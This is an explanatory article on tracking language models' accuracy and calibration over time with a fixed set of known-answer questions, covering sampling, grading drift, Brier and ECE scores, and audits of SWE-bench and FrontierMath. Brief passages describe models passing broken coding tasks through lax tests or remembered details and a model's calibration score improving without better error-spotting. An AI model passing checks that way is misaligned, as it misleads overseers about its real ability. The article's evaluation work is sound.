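# Measuring the accuracy and calibration of language models over time against questions with known answers

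## What is compared when a model is tested against known answers

A language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text, and people often ask it questions whose answers they can't check. Suppose a user has relied on the same model for months for tax questions, medical leaflets and letters in a language she does not read. Lately the answers seem worse, but she can't be sure. She writes down 100 questions whose answers she knows, asks the model the same 100 every Monday, and records how many it gets right. A clinical laboratory similarly measures a control sample of known concentration at the start of a shift and holds back patients' results if the reading is off. The control sample is useful only if it resembles patients' blood and stays stable in storage. Her 100 questions must likewise resemble the ones she normally asks and remain stable over time.

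Her fixed collection of questions is a reference set, and each Monday's pass through it is a run. Suppose she counts 84 right answers one week and 79 a month later. The model may have got worse, but several other things could have caused the same drop, and telling them apart requires knowing something about how the answers are produced.

### How a model produces an answer

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude, Anthropic's model, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. The model computes a score for every token that could come next. The software then converts the scores into probabilities and samples one token, meaning that it draws one at random with those probabilities. That token is added to the text before the model scores the next one, so an early draw can determine the whole answer. If "Sydney" has a 15% chance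 of being the first word of a reply about Australia's capital, roughly one reply in seven will start with the wrong city, and the rest of the reply will usually fit that start.

Temperature is the setting that controls how strongly the odds favour the top-scoring token. The software divides every score z by the temperature T before it computes the probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

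Neo4j, a database company, works this through for three candidate words in its training material:

| Temperature | spaceman | toy | friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1.0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2.0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

These figures fit scores that are one point apart. At temperature 1, each word is about 2.7 times as likely as the next one down. At 0.5, the gap doubles to two points and the ratio rises to about 7.4. The order of the words never changes. A low temperature makes answers more repeatable, but not necessarily more correct. If "toy" had been the right word, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would have halved the chance of choosing it.

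Anthropic warns its customers not to count on identical answers even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the top-scoring token. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, attributed the variation to server load in a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. A provider processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes with traffic and affects the order in which the machine adds numbers. Computers round the numbers they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total. Where two tokens have almost equal scores, that difference is enough to change which one ranks first. The company rejected a common explanation, that the order depends on which of many parallel processors finishes first, because the computation usually contains no step where that matters.

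Some users can't choose the temperature. Real Python, a programming tutorial site, reports that Anthropic's API (the interface other programs use to access its models) rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer. This lets the model build on what it has already written, for example by splitting 387 × 46 into two easier multiplications and a sum. OpenAI says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which users of its API do not see. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI's scale runs from "none" to "max", though some models support only part of it. Defaults differ between models, so using the default does not hold reasoning effort constant. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, gpt-5.1 does no reasoning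 by default, while all earlier models default to medium. Claude Opus 5.5 also defaults to medium, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* adds that customers cannot switch its reasoning off.

### Prompts, sessions and names

The model usually receives more text than the question itself. The company behind a product usually puts a system prompt before the question, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. The model also receives what has already been written in the session, meaning one continuous conversation. If our user asks all 100 questions in a single session, the model receives question 60 along with the 59 earlier questions and answers, and an early mistake may affect later replies. Models also differ in what they carry over. OpenAI designed its GPT-5.6 models to reuse the available reasoning from earlier turns by default, whereas its earlier models carried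 over only the questions and replies. Starting a new session for each question prevents earlier questions and answers from affecting later replies.

A model's name may not identify a single model, either. It can refer to a snapshot, which is one fixed, dated version, or it can be an alias, which the provider may later point to a different snapshot. For instance, chat-latest is an alias for the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, and according to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, the company will regularly update the snapshot behind it. Users can't always tell from a name whether it is an alias. On Anthropic's API, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias and claude-sonnet-4-6 is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*.

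A test run on a given day therefore measures a system made up of a model, the software that serves it, and settings, some of which the user controls.

### Items and marks

An item is one question in the test together with its accepted answer, and the accepted answers make up the answer key. A grader compares each reply with the key and marks it right or wrong. The grader can be a person, a program that matches text, or another language model. Accuracy is the share of items that the system answers correctly:

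accuracy = items marked right / all items in the reference set

When two runs use the same items, the change in accuracy is the number of items gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of items. A fall from 84 correct answers to 79 could be five losses and no gains, or fifteen losses and ten gains. In the second case, 25 items changed, although the total fell by only five. Our user can tell which happened only if she keeps the mark for every item, not just the weekly total.

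### What can move a score between two dates

Six things can change the score: the model, the software and settings around it, the test questions, the grading, chance, and the world the questions are about.

The model changes when an alias moves to a new snapshot, and the user may not hear about it. New snapshots tend to be better overall but can be worse at particular tasks. OpenAI acknowledged this in 2023 and gave it as the reason for letting customers stay on a fixed version. The developer-forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model* quotes the passage. A user who asks only about tax could see the model's score on her questions fall after an update that improved most of the provider's own measurements.

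The software and settings around a model can change while the model stays the same. In early 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes outside the model. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. On March 26, it introduced a bug that discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn once a session had been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies, and one evaluation later showed that this caused a 3% drop. None of these changes affected the API, so a user who worked in Claude Code but ran her 100 questions through the API would have seen no decline. She should therefore test the system in the form she uses.

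A cap on reply length can lower a model's measured accuracy. OpenAI warns that reasoning can use up the whole cap before any visible text appears. A grader will mark the empty reply wrong, even if the model would have answered correctly with a higher cap.

The items change when someone rewords them, replaces them or adds to them. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on questions from five public question sets. One of the sets, BoolQ, supplies a short passage with each question. On the BoolQ questions whose answers can change over time, when the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct saw the question alone, its answers matched present-day facts more often than the answer key, by 2.67 percentage points. When the passage came before the question, its answers matched the key more often than the facts, by 12.22 points. An item can also lose its value without being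 edited if it enters a model's training data, which is called contamination.

A change in grading can change a score even if every reply stays the same. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports eight models' scores on questions about current facts under two grading rules. On the questions from Wikipedia, the average score was 21.7% lower when a reply had to give the right date as well as the right answer. If our user became stricter about dates between March and April, she would record a decline caused entirely by her grading.

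Sampling and server load can make scores vary by chance. Suppose the system always gets 75 of the 100 items right, always gets 15 wrong, and gets each of the other ten right half the time. Its score will average 80, but in about 11% of weeks it will be below 78 or above 82, even though the system hasn't changed.

An answer key can also become wrong because the world changes. The question set SelfAware, from 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but the correct answer is now India, so a model that gives the current answer is marked wrong. Jiang and colleagues looked at the time-sensitive questions in their five sets and found that by July 2025 the key was out of date for 24% of them in the best case and 64% in the worst. GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer and was marked wrong for it on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set. These are shares of the time-sensitive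 questions, not of the whole sets. They are also rough, because an automatic search supplied the current answers, and when people checked it, its reading of the evidence was correct only about 90% of the time. A user who includes prices, office-holders or records among her 100 questions should still expect some of her answer key to go out of date.

### Four different questions

People can ask at least four questions about a series of weekly scores: how good the system is, whether it has changed, whether its confidence can be believed, and whether its next answer is right. These questions are easy to confuse, and guidance on testing does not always help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that test AI, excludes the interpretation of results from its best-practice document on running evaluations.

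A reference set directly tests whether the system has changed. The questions, answer key and grader stay fixed, so a difference between two runs points to a change in the system, once the user has allowed for chance and removed questions whose answers in the key are out of date. Even badly chosen questions can reveal a change, although they will miss changes in subjects they do not cover.

The reference set directly measures the system's performance only on the 100 items in it. In its report AI 800-3 (2026), NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider range of questions the test is meant to represent. The two may differ and need separate calculations, as the trade publication Executive Gov notes in its account of the report.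 NIST tested one method of estimating generalized accuracy on 22 language models and three tests, using a statistical model that also estimates how hard each item is. However, no statistical model can use a test of capital cities to measure knowledge of tax law. If our user's 100 questions are about capital cities because those were easy to check, her 84% describes the system's knowledge of capital cities.

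The user can also use the reference set to check whether the system's confidence is reliable, by recording the probability the system gives that each answer is right. If it gives 90% confidence on 40 of the items and gets 28 of them right, its accuracy on those items is 70%, and the user should discount its next "90%" accordingly. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of right answers, and the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) are two common measures of it. Calibration is separate from quality, since a system that gives 50% confidence every time and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated on those items but not much use.

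The reference set does not directly show whether the next answer will be right, which is what the user cares about most on any given day. An accuracy of 84% is an average over many questions. If her real questions closely resemble the test items, which is a large assumption, it gives her the odds that a reply is right before she reads it, but it doesn't identify the 16 wrong answers in every 100. The system can score well, stay the same from week to week and state its confidence accurately, and still give her the wrong date for her tax return.

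## Calibration: whether stated confidence matches the rate of correct answers

If our user records the system's stated confidence beside each mark, every Monday's run gives her 100 pairs. Each pair consists of a confidence c between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The system is perfectly calibrated if the answers it gives at each confidence level are right at exactly that rate:

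P(y = 1 | c) = c, for every value of c that the system states

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as the match between stated confidence and the rate of correct answers. This definition applies only to groups of answers. A single wrong answer given at 0.9 confidence doesn't show poor calibration, since a perfectly calibrated system gets one in ten answers wrong at that confidence.

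Accuracy does not depend on stated confidence. Discrimination, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, depends only on the order of the confidence values. A system that is right 95% of the time and always states 0.6 is accurate but badly calibrated, and it doesn't discriminate at all. A system that states 0.3 whenever it is right and 0.2 whenever it is wrong discriminates perfectly, but anyone who took those values at face value would reject all its correct answers.

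### One example, four measures

Suppose in the first run the system gives 80 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 64 are right, and 20 answers with 0.6 confidence, of which 10 are right. A month later it again gets 74 right, but it states 0.95 confidence in every answer.

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

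In the first run, each of the 64 right answers given at 0.9 confidence adds 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.6, each right answer adds 0.16 and each wrong one adds 0.36. The total is 18.8 over 100 questions, so the Brier score is 0.188.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into confidence bands and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, weighted by the number of answers:

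ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − mean confidence_b|

In the first run, answers given with 0.9 confidence were right 80% of the time, and those given with 0.6 confidence were right 50% of the time. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.10 in both groups, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is also 0.10.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one:

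AUROC = (pairs with the right answer higher + half the tied pairs) / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

The first run has 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. The right answer had the higher confidence in 640 of them, and 1,124 were ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore 1,202 / 1,924, or about 0.62, compared with 0.5 for chance.

| | First run | A month later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74% | 74% |
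| Mean confidence | 84% | 95% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.237 |
| AUROC | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Accuracy alone would have shown no change, but a month later the user can no longer use the stated confidence to decide which answers to check first. In the first run, she could catch 10 of the 26 mistakes by double-checking the 20 answers at 0.6, a fifth of the total.

AUROC can also fall below 0.5. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study, researchers asked six models to guess an author's age from the writing. Three of them (a Gemini model, GPT-4o and a Grok model) tended to be more confident when they were wrong. A user who checked only those models' low-confidence answers on that task would have checked the more accurate ones.

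### What the Brier score contains

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination with how hard the questions are, and some algebra separates them. Take all the answers that share one confidence c, and let a be their accuracy. Their average squared gap is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Averaging over all the groups and rearranging gives

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where A is the overall accuracy and

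reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N)(c_b − a_b)²

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N)(a_b − A)²

uncertainty = A(1 − A)

The name "reliability" is confusing because a high value is bad. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), a study of people's judgments about cells, describes reliability as calibration error and resolution as discrimination. Resolution is large when answers given at different confidence levels have very different accuracies. Uncertainty depends only on overall accuracy and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the answers are right.

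In the first run, reliability is 0.010, resolution 0.0144 and uncertainty 0.1924, which gives a Brier score of 0.188. A month later, reliability has risen to 0.0441 and resolution has fallen to zero. Our user can correct the rise in reliability more easily than the loss of resolution. If she had subtracted 0.1 from every confidence in the first run, the reliability term would have vanished and the Brier score would have been 0.178. A month later, she can subtract 0.21 and bring the ECE to zero, but the Brier score only falls to 0.192, because subtracting the same amount from every confidence can't restore resolution.

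The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the system states c. The expected score is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (c − p)² + p(1 − p)

The stated confidence c does not affect the second part, and the first part is zero only when c = p. When p = 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21 and stating 0.95 gives 0.2725.

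ECE lacks this property. A system that is right 74% of the time and attaches 0.74 to every answer has an ECE of zero, like the system that always says 50%, which is why Wang and colleagues also report AUROC. In our example, this system's Brier score would be 0.192, slightly worse than the first run's 0.188, even though its ECE would be better than the first run's 0.10.

Wang and colleagues saw something close to this when they trained Qwen3-8B with an existing method that gives the model a point for a right answer and deducts the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome. ECE fell during training, but AUROC did not improve. They conclude that the model had changed how often it gave each of a few habitual confidence values until its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. A company that published only the ECE could truthfully report better calibration even though its users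 were no better at spotting errors.

ECE also depends on the choice of bands. If 50 answers at 0.9 are right 80% of the time and 50 answers at 0.6 are right 70% of the time, two separate bands give an ECE of 0.10. A single wide band gives zero, because the overconfidence and the underconfidence cancel. Small bands cause the opposite trouble. Even if the system's answers at 0.6 were right exactly 60% of the time in the long run, the share in any 20 of them would miss 60% by almost nine points on average. ECE counts every miss as error, whichever direction it goes in, so a short reference set makes a well-calibrated system look worse than it is. (Whether a change in the Brier score between two runs is more than luck needs its own test.)

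If she can keep only one number besides accuracy, the Brier score is the better choice. But she should keep the stated confidence for each answer and whether it was correct, because she can calculate the other measures from those pairs later.

### Where the confidence comes from

All these measures need a c for every answer, and researchers obtain it in several ways that do not give the same number.

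A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, a researcher can estimate the model's confidence in option B by dividing the probability of "B" as the next token by the total for all the options. This requires access to token probabilities, which many providers do not give. It also works badly for open questions, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways and the probability of one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the claim. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability mostly reflects the sentence before the answer. For example, after "therefore the answer should be", the token "C" is almost certain to follow if the reasoning has already settled on C. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* after planning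 to compare token probabilities with stated confidence.

The comparison covered GPT-4o and two Llama models. Stated confidence and token probabilities had similar expected calibration errors (ECEs). Stated confidence was usually slightly better calibrated, and token probabilities were usually higher.

Asking a model for a number is easy and works with any system, but a small difference in the request changes what the number means. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models how likely they were to succeed at a computer task before they attempted it, and averaged five estimates. Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for each option after some reasoning. The first number measures confidence about a kind of task, and the second measures confidence in a particular answer, which the model may doubt even when the task looked easy.

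Models also tend to state the same few high numbers. When Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from three small models on a set of mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers also clustered at high values. Larger and newer models can do the same. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all its answers between 90 and 100, while Claude Fable 5 used more of the scale. A model whose stated confidences cluster at a few high values resembles the second run in our example, and its AUROC will probably be poor however accurate it is.

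The third way is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. If eight of ten replies give the same date, the confidence in that date is 0.8. This requires no special access, but it takes ten queries per question instead of one, and it doesn't work at temperature 0, where the replies will mostly agree whatever the question. Agreement also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, as it may if it learned the wrong filing deadline from an outdated web page.

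*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods of measuring confidence on the same pieces of written reasoning. The first uses the model's internal numerical states together with its token probabilities, the second uses token probabilities alone, and the third uses agreement among ten alternative continuations of each step. For the model QwQ-32B on very hard questions, the average confidences were 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively, while its accuracy was 11%. On olympiad mathematics, they were 0.89, 0.80 and 0.79, and its accuracy was 87%. These figures are only loosely comparable with accuracy, because they measure confidence in the steps of an argument rather than in the final answer, and the token-based figure depends on a scale the researchers had to choose. The methods still disagree enough that our user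 should use one method and one wording throughout. Otherwise, a switch from stated numbers to agreement could look like a change in the system.

Early results were more hopeful. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that models could give well-calibrated confidence when prompted suitably. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before post-training, the later stage in which developers use people's ratings to shape a model's answers. Calibration was noticeably worse afterwards, possibly because people prefer confident answers and training reinforces what they prefer. These results concern old models and mostly multiple-choice questions, so they don't establish whether a current chatbot's answers are correct 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence.

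### ConfidenceBench

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 systems, three of which were GPT-5 at different levels of reasoning effort. The questions fell into four groups of 50: spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known texts, and facts the model could not know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Each system answered every question three times at temperature 1 and gave a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. One human volunteer took the same test with internet access and a minute per question.

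The table gives some of the results. The last column, A(1 − A), is the Brier score a system would get if it stated its average accuracy, A, as its confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
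| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasise that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. At the top of the table the evidence for this is thin, since the two leaders' Brier scores are equal to three decimals and vary by more than that between runs. The last column gives a better reason to believe it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview owes more of its good score to knowing the answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 owes more to knowing which of its answers to doubt. Lower down, GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy, 70.5% and 69.4%, but Brier scores of 0.133 and 0.213.

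The researchers also report that five of the 15 systems did worse than a "calibrated-random" baseline of 0.1875, the expected Brier score of someone who guesses among four options and always states 25% confidence. This is a strange comparison, because the guesser scores well partly by being wrong a predictable three times in four. Claude Opus 4.1 missed the baseline with a score of 0.191, even though it answered two-thirds of the questions correctly. Its confidence still carried information, since it would have scored a worse 0.220 by stating its average every time. The same defence does not apply to Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which also missed the baseline.

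The prompt may explain some of the measured confidence. It told the models that 25 means a random guess, and on the unknowable questions they tended to state 25 even though they guessed right much more often than that. Refusals also affect the results, because some models declined to quote copyrighted books and the researchers scored each refusal as a random answer at 25%. GPT-5 Nano refused 18.7% of the time.

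GPT-5's Brier score was 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at standard and 0.121 at high. A provider that lowers the default reasoning effort can therefore change calibration as well as accuracy, which matters to anyone who tests the same system repeatedly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from nearly 1,000 specialists. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page lists each model's calibration error beside its accuracy. This error is a root-mean-square version of ECE. It squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. When the test came out, models typically scored under 10% with calibration errors above 80%, so they were highly confident in answers that were almost always wrong.

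Accuracy and calibration error have both improved since then, but unevenly. In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 45.9% and a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 had 34.4% and 46%, according to Scale's figures as reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*. By autumn, the best entry on the leaderboard had reached an accuracy of 54.8%, with a calibration error of 39%. The next two entries were effectively tied on accuracy, at 46.5% and 46.4%, but had calibration errors of 20% and 51%.

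Part of the measured calibration error comes from mistakes in the answer key. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) rechecked the questions and corrected 1,143 of them. On the text questions where they had changed the problem or its answer, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Over all the text questions, its calibration error fell from 45% to 36%. A correct answer given with 0.95 confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum behind a Brier score, but it adds 0.90 if the key wrongly marks it incorrect. The corrections may somewhat favor the models, because the checkers used models' answers as part of their evidence, although human experts made the final decisions. Every model that Zhai and colleagues tested was still far from calibrated after the corrections.

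The way the organisers chose the questions also raises the calibration error. They accepted an open-ended question for review only if several leading models of the time got it wrong. A model's confidence will look too high on a set of questions chosen because it got them wrong, even if it was perfectly calibrated on the full set they came from. The effect should be weaker for later models that played no part in the selection. Still, a calibration error of 50% on this test does not mean that a model's stated confidence of 90% on a tax question should be lowered by 50 points.

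### Confidence changes less than difficulty does

Michael and colleagues studied this dependence on difficulty directly. They registered their main analyses in advance, which limits the scope for picking a flattering one afterwards, and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. But the average conceals large differences among the question sets, as the figures for GPT-4o show:

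| Question set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 96.9% | 92.0% | 0.05 |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 93.1% | 79.4% | 0.15 |
| BoolQ (true or false) | 85.3% | 93.3% | 0.08 |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 36.1% | 85.6% | 0.50 |

GPT-4o's confidence was higher on the logic puzzles than on the reading questions, though its accuracy was far lower. Its ECE was ten times as large on LSAT-AR as on SciQ.

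Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval, a test in which only the difficulty varies. They told a model, for example, that an American man had reached the age of 25. The model guessed his age at death and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables provide the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare the stated probability with the true one instead of marking each guess right or wrong. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, and the true figure was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, and the true figure was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists have known of this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

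LifeEval also separates accuracy from calibration unusually clearly, because no model can guess better than the life tables allow and nearly all the models guessed about equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.8% with a mean confidence of 53.4%, for an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.025. Claude Haiku 3 scored 53.0% with a mean confidence of 79.8%, for an ECE of 0.267. The five models marketed as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other six.

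Some models had probably memorized the life tables during training. An automated check found strong signs of this in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and in none of Claude Haiku 3's. The hard-easy effect remained after all the suspect answers were removed, but only 35 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers and 36 of GPT-o3's were left. The evidence that reasoning models handle difficulty better is therefore weaker than it appears from the overall averages.

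Michael and colleagues favour an explanation of the effect that comes from research on people. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through the signs of difficulty that the model detects, and those signs are unreliable. Wang and colleagues saw this in Qwen3-8B even after training it to be calibrated. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but its confidence was only 9.7% lower, roughly one point for every four. If a system like that is perfectly calibrated on questions it gets right 80% of the time, it will state about 75% confidence on questions it gets right 60% of the time and about 85% on questions it always gets right. It will be overconfident on the harder questions and underconfident on the easier ones without having a general bias in either direction.

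### When the reference set gets harder

Suppose our user decides her questions are too easy and replaces 20 of the easy ones with hard ones, while the system stays the same. On easy questions, the system states a confidence of 0.9 and is right 95% of the time. On hard ones, it states 0.7 and is right 40% of the time.

| | 80 easy, 20 hard | 60 easy, 40 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 84% | 73% |
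| Mean confidence | 86% | 82% |
| ECE | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Brier score | 0.106 | 0.162 |

Every measure is worse. The ECE rises because the hard questions, which have a 30-point gap, now make up more of the total. The Brier score would have risen even for a perfectly calibrated system, because its uncertainty term grows as accuracy falls towards 50%. Brier scores from different question sets are therefore not comparable.

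If she reports the two groups separately, the false alarm disappears. The easy questions show 90% confidence and 95% accuracy both before and after the swap, and the hard ones show 70% and 40%. She can also combine the groups in their old proportions to recover the old ECE of 0.10. The separate figures also show that the system's 0.9 is a little too low and its 0.7 is far too high. She can't see this from the overall overconfidence of two points in the first column, which makes the system's stated confidence look reliable. She probably relies on the system most for the hard questions, where it is far too confident.

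She has to decide which questions are hard before she marks the run. If she sorts them by how the system did that week, the "hard" group will contain its unlucky answers, and the system will look overconfident on that group even if it is perfectly calibrated. LifeEval avoids this by taking difficulty from the life tables. She could use results from earlier runs or from other models, though difficulty depends partly on the system. DeepSeek-R1, for example, got 95% of the logic puzzles that GPT-4o failed. Splitting 100 questions into groups also leaves few in each, so the figures for each group will be noisier than the overall figures.

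A public test already has this problem. Scale Labs reports that in September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a version of HLE-Rolling, an updated edition of Humanity's Last Exam, with some easy questions replaced by harder ones and errors corrected using a year of checks and outside feedback. The harder questions should make a model look worse calibrated, while the corrections should make it look better, judging by what Zhai and colleagues found. The two totals don't show which effect is larger. Comparisons of a model's calibration across the two editions should therefore use only the questions that appear in both with identical wording and the same accepted answer.

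## What makes a set of known answers usable as a fixed reference

In the first week, our user can replace a bad question without losing anything. After six months of Monday runs, any replacement makes the new scores harder to compare with the old ones, so it is worth choosing well at the start. A good question meets four conditions, though few questions meet them all for long. Its accepted answer is right and will stay right. The model has not seen it in training. The system gets it right sometimes but not always. It also resembles what she really asks.

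### Wrong keys

Specialists wrote and reviewed some of the best-known test sets, but later audits found many faults in them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks, each built from a real problem report in an open-source project. A model reads the report and changes the code, and hidden automated tests, which serve as the answer key, check whether the change works. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks.

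OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check. Engineers examined the 138 tasks that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests rejected working solutions that differed in some detail from the original. One task's tests, for example, looked for a function called get_annotation, which the task description didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

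These percentages apply only to the 138 tasks audited. The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full 500, and did not examine the remaining 362. Because it covered only tasks that a model often failed, it was likely to miss the opposite fault, a test so lax that wrong code passes.

OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the set is broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole set, which found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's count is broader because it also includes tasks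 with lax tests.

Models had nevertheless reached a pass rate of 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks could not be passed. Models must therefore be passing some of the broken tasks, either because the tests accept incomplete work or because the models guess or remember details they were never given, so a faulty answer key can raise a score as well as lower it.

FrontierMath, a set of 350 very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, also had errors in 42% of its problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in June 2026, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly the same.

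An earlier repair, recorded in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, shows why it's worth saving every reply. In January 2026, Epoch found faults in two problems. One fault was in the grading program, so Epoch graded the old replies again. The other was in the problem's wording, so Epoch had to run the corrected problem on every model that had scored over 10%. Our user can always re-grade replies she has kept, but she can repeat a question only if the old version of the system is still available.

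A wrong key does little harm to a comparison over time while the system's answer to that item stays the same, because it adds or removes the same point every week. It can distort the comparison when the answer changes. Suppose 5 of the 100 keys are wrong because they came from an outdated tax page, and the model had learned the same wrong figures. If a new version has learned the right figures, its score on those items drops by 5 points even though its answers improved.

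| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 95 items with sound keys | 79 | 81 |
| Matches the 5 wrong keys | 5 | 0 |
| Recorded score | 84 | 81 |
| Answers that are actually right | 79 | 86 |

If some of the reference answers are wrong, an evaluator can record a fall of three points when the system has improved by seven. Before she concludes that the system got worse, she should look up the answer again for every item that flipped, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If she rechecks only the losses, her corrections will nearly always favour the newer version.

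### Answers that change with time

The simplest way to keep an answer key from going out of date is to put a date in the question. The answer to "What is the filing deadline?" may change every year, but the answer to "What was the filing deadline for 2024 returns?" stays the same. However, dated questions can't show whether the system answers questions about current rules accurately. An evaluator who relies on it for those can keep a few undated questions in a separate group, look up their answers before each run, and leave them out of the main score.

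Programming tasks can go out of date when the software used to run them changes. OpenAI reported that some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail merely because the code ran under a different version of Python.

### How items leak

A model that has trained on an item may answer it correctly and still fail on similar ones. The most obvious way for an item to enter training data is through publication. SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from public code that many providers train on. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks over 15 turns each, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact details of the wording for some tasks.

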